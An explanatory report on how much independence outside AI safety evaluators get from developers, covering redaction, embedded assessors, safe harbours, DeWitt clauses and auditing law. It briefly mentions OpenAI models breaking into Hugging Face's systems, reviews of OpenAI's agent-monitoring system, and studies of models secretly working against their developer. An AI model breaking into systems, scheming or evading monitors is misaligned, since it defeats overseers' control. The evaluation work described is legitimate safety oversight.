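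After the test, the developer may review the report. In 2025, METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested the risks of gpt-oss, its open-weight models. METR (2025) originally mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft, but OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR's conclusions didn't change, but readers lost some evidence of how OpenAI responded to one of METR's recommendations.

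Evaluators' hope of being invited back can influence a report before the company reads it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps, though they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. Reuters reports that they edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments but stood by their findings. They also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This is unusually direct evidence of the pressure because it comes from the evaluators themselves.

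### Testing a released model

An academic who tests a released model through its public interface avoids most of these pressures. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, that outsiders can publish freely about released models, but that testing before release involves a confidentiality agreement or prior approval.

| What the developer controls | Evaluator testing before release | Academic testing a released model |
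|---|---|---|
| Early access | Can't start without it | Doesn't need it |
| Usage limits | Often shares a small allowance | Has an ordinary customer's limits |
| Time before release | Has to finish before the launch to inform it | Has no deadline |
| Terms of service | Usually signs a separate contract as well | Can lose the account for breaking them |
| Confidentiality | Often can't publish what the company considers secret | Has no secrets to protect |
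| Approval of reports | May need it | Doesn't need it |
| Future access | May lose the next invitation | Can test the next model as a customer |

An academic laboratory is less independent if it relies on free credits from an AI company or hopes for early access to the company's next model. Even a paying customer depends on the company to keep the model available long enough for others to repeat the test, and sends the company the test questions on every run.

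Public testing also produces results later. For a mathematics benchmark, a score two weeks after launch is almost as useful as one on launch day. But companies use some models internally before releasing them, and outsiders without special access can't test those. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a model with harmful aims could already do damage during training or internal tests.

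### The October 2026 negotiations

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Both companies were planning to let assessors work in their offices.

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. The companies feared that assessors could take trade secrets to a rival. To prevent this, they discussed having employees watch the assessors at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

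This fear is reasonable, since METR works with several competing developers. But an evaluator may need the same information to support its conclusions. For example, it can hardly explain why a company's progress has sped up without describing how the company does its research. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company decides what counts as confidential, such a clause can give it something close to a veto over what the evaluator publishes.

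Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and choice of what to publish. For new evaluators, it kept the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

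An agreement from that summer was stricter than OpenAI's description. METR and Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. They expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

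### The terms for embedded assessors

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak, because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work.

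Only METR has this level of access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes a three-tier scheme. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, which reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's publications and said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

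OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, will review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the work of Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of models, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

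| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | None | No general veto, but Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Redaction | Only in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions |
| Delay | None in the reported terms | OpenAI can request one |
| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
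| Talking to staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Apollo can talk mainly to staff whom OpenAI has approved |

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic's promise that METR can publicly describe the redactions, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Apollo has a similar right. OpenAI also agreed not to request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

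In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI reserves the right to request delays to publication. A request is weaker than a veto if the assessor can refuse it, but a long delay can do almost as much harm. A report on a model's weaknesses is much less useful once a newer model has replaced it.

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

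Critics thought these terms fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz objected that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

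#### How much redaction can hide

Even when a company gives up its veto, readers may not see the evidence. METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic came from a separate, earlier arrangement. METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and was free to publish its main conclusions, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence, and includes a table of what METR could and couldn't discuss.

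Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Anyone who wants evaluators to withhold test problems to avoid speeding up AI should take the second reason seriously. But both are reasons to hide the same facts, so readers can't tell which one led to a particular redaction. The right to comment on redactions helps because METR has seen the hidden evidence and can object if a reason seems weak.

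### Legal protection for independent researchers

Researchers outside these agreements have different problems. Adan and colleagues note that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. The risk is small for someone testing a model on school mathematics problems but larger for someone testing whether it will help with a cyberattack, because those prompts look like misuse and the company's software may suspend the account.

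*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for such research. A company can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal by their prompts alone, so the paper suggests having universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers. Researchers could also appeal a suspension to an independent reviewer.

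The idea has had only partial success, although hundreds of people signed an open letter supporting it. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a related exemption from the law against bypassing digital locks. The office found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

The European Union went further in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that pose the greatest risks, signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators who meet certain conditions. They also promise not to delay the publication of findings for more than 30 business days, unless publication would significantly increase those risks. This comes close to what Longpre and colleagues wanted,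 but companies can still decide which evaluators qualify for special access, using criteria they publish.

American researchers still lack a general protection of this kind. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) again recommended safe harbours for auditors who follow established good practice. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter that also called for protection from retaliation.

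#### DeWitt clauses

Some software licences have forbidden customers to publish test results. In 1983 *Benchmarking Database Systems* (Bitton, DeWitt and Turbyfill) compared several database programs, and Oracle's did badly. Oracle then barred its customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission. Other database companies copied the rule, which became known as the DeWitt clause after David DeWitt of the University of Wisconsin.

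Researchers often avoided breaking these clauses by hiding a product's name. A 2009 comparison that DeWitt co-wrote calls one commercial database "DBMS-X". Other researchers could learn from the results, but customers couldn't use them to choose a product.

Some companies have since stopped using these clauses. In 2003 a New York court barred Network Associates, the maker of McAfee antivirus software, from using one. The court objected to misleading wording that made the ban look like an official rule, so its decision did not invalidate every such clause. In 2021 the data company Databricks dropped its ban and allowed competitors to publish tests of its product if they let Databricks publish tests of theirs.

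Academics regularly publish scores for released AI models without asking permission. If developers added DeWitt clauses to their public terms, academics would lose this freedom, which is their main advantage over evaluators with early access. The consent clause in the contract Reuters saw is narrower because it covers only confidential information, but almost everything about a model may be confidential before release.

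### Proposals for auditors and verification bodies

Several proposals would replace private bargaining with common rules. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a developer's safety and security as a whole, with access to internal records, staff and the workings of its models. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's. The company could correct factual errors in a report but would lose the power to approve it and could not influence its conclusions. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor.

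Under the proposal, the public might get a redacted report, while the company's board and in some cases regulators would get the full one. In METR's case, a regulator with the full report could have judged whether Anthropic's redactions were justified.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Auditors at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet technically feasible. Many of the paper's contributors work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from more auditing.

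An audit can give an evaluator good terms, but only if the developer agrees to be audited. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers and government buyers will demand audits, which would make refusal expensive. They also propose a body that would oversee auditors and could revoke their accreditation. This would give auditors a reason to resist pressure from a company, though the company could still replace them.

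*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines the licensed verification bodies that Fathom and others have proposed. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to a particular version of a system in a particular use, and that checks should continue after release. Continued checks would make a short testing period before launch less of a problem, because an evaluator that ran out of time could finish later. But developers update their models often, so the evaluator would also need access more often.

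A licence shows that an evaluator is competent and independent, but it doesn't give the evaluator access to a developer's models. Developers can refuse all testing unless the law requires them to allow it. The law must also specify what access they must give, how long the evaluator has and what it may publish, or developers can limit the test by setting those terms themselves.

### What the law requires

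American law requires little outside evaluation so far. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets organisations earn state designation as verification bodies, but Kalkar and colleagues note that it doesn't require any developer to use them. AI auditors have until 2029 to join the state's new registry. An earlier California law, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but doesn't require them to involve any.

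Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315, which requires large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit focused on catastrophic risks every year from 2028. Connecticut has authorised a pilot in which the state can select up to five verification bodies to test AI systems against its standards. Virginia has asked a state commission to study whether such bodies would be useful.

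The FRONTIER AI Act, a federal bill that has not become law, would require an assessment by a licensed body every six months. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in September 2026, lists independent evaluation among its four safety measures but doesn't specify how evaluations should work. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, and lets the European Commission run its own evaluations or appoint independent experts to run them. Companies that sign the code of practice also agree to use qualified outside evaluators before release, unless a model is at least as safe as a similar one already assessed or they can't find a suitable evaluator. Under the code, evaluators should get "appropriate" access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point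 out that it doesn't define the term. They propose a common way to describe the kinds and levels of access an evaluator receives.
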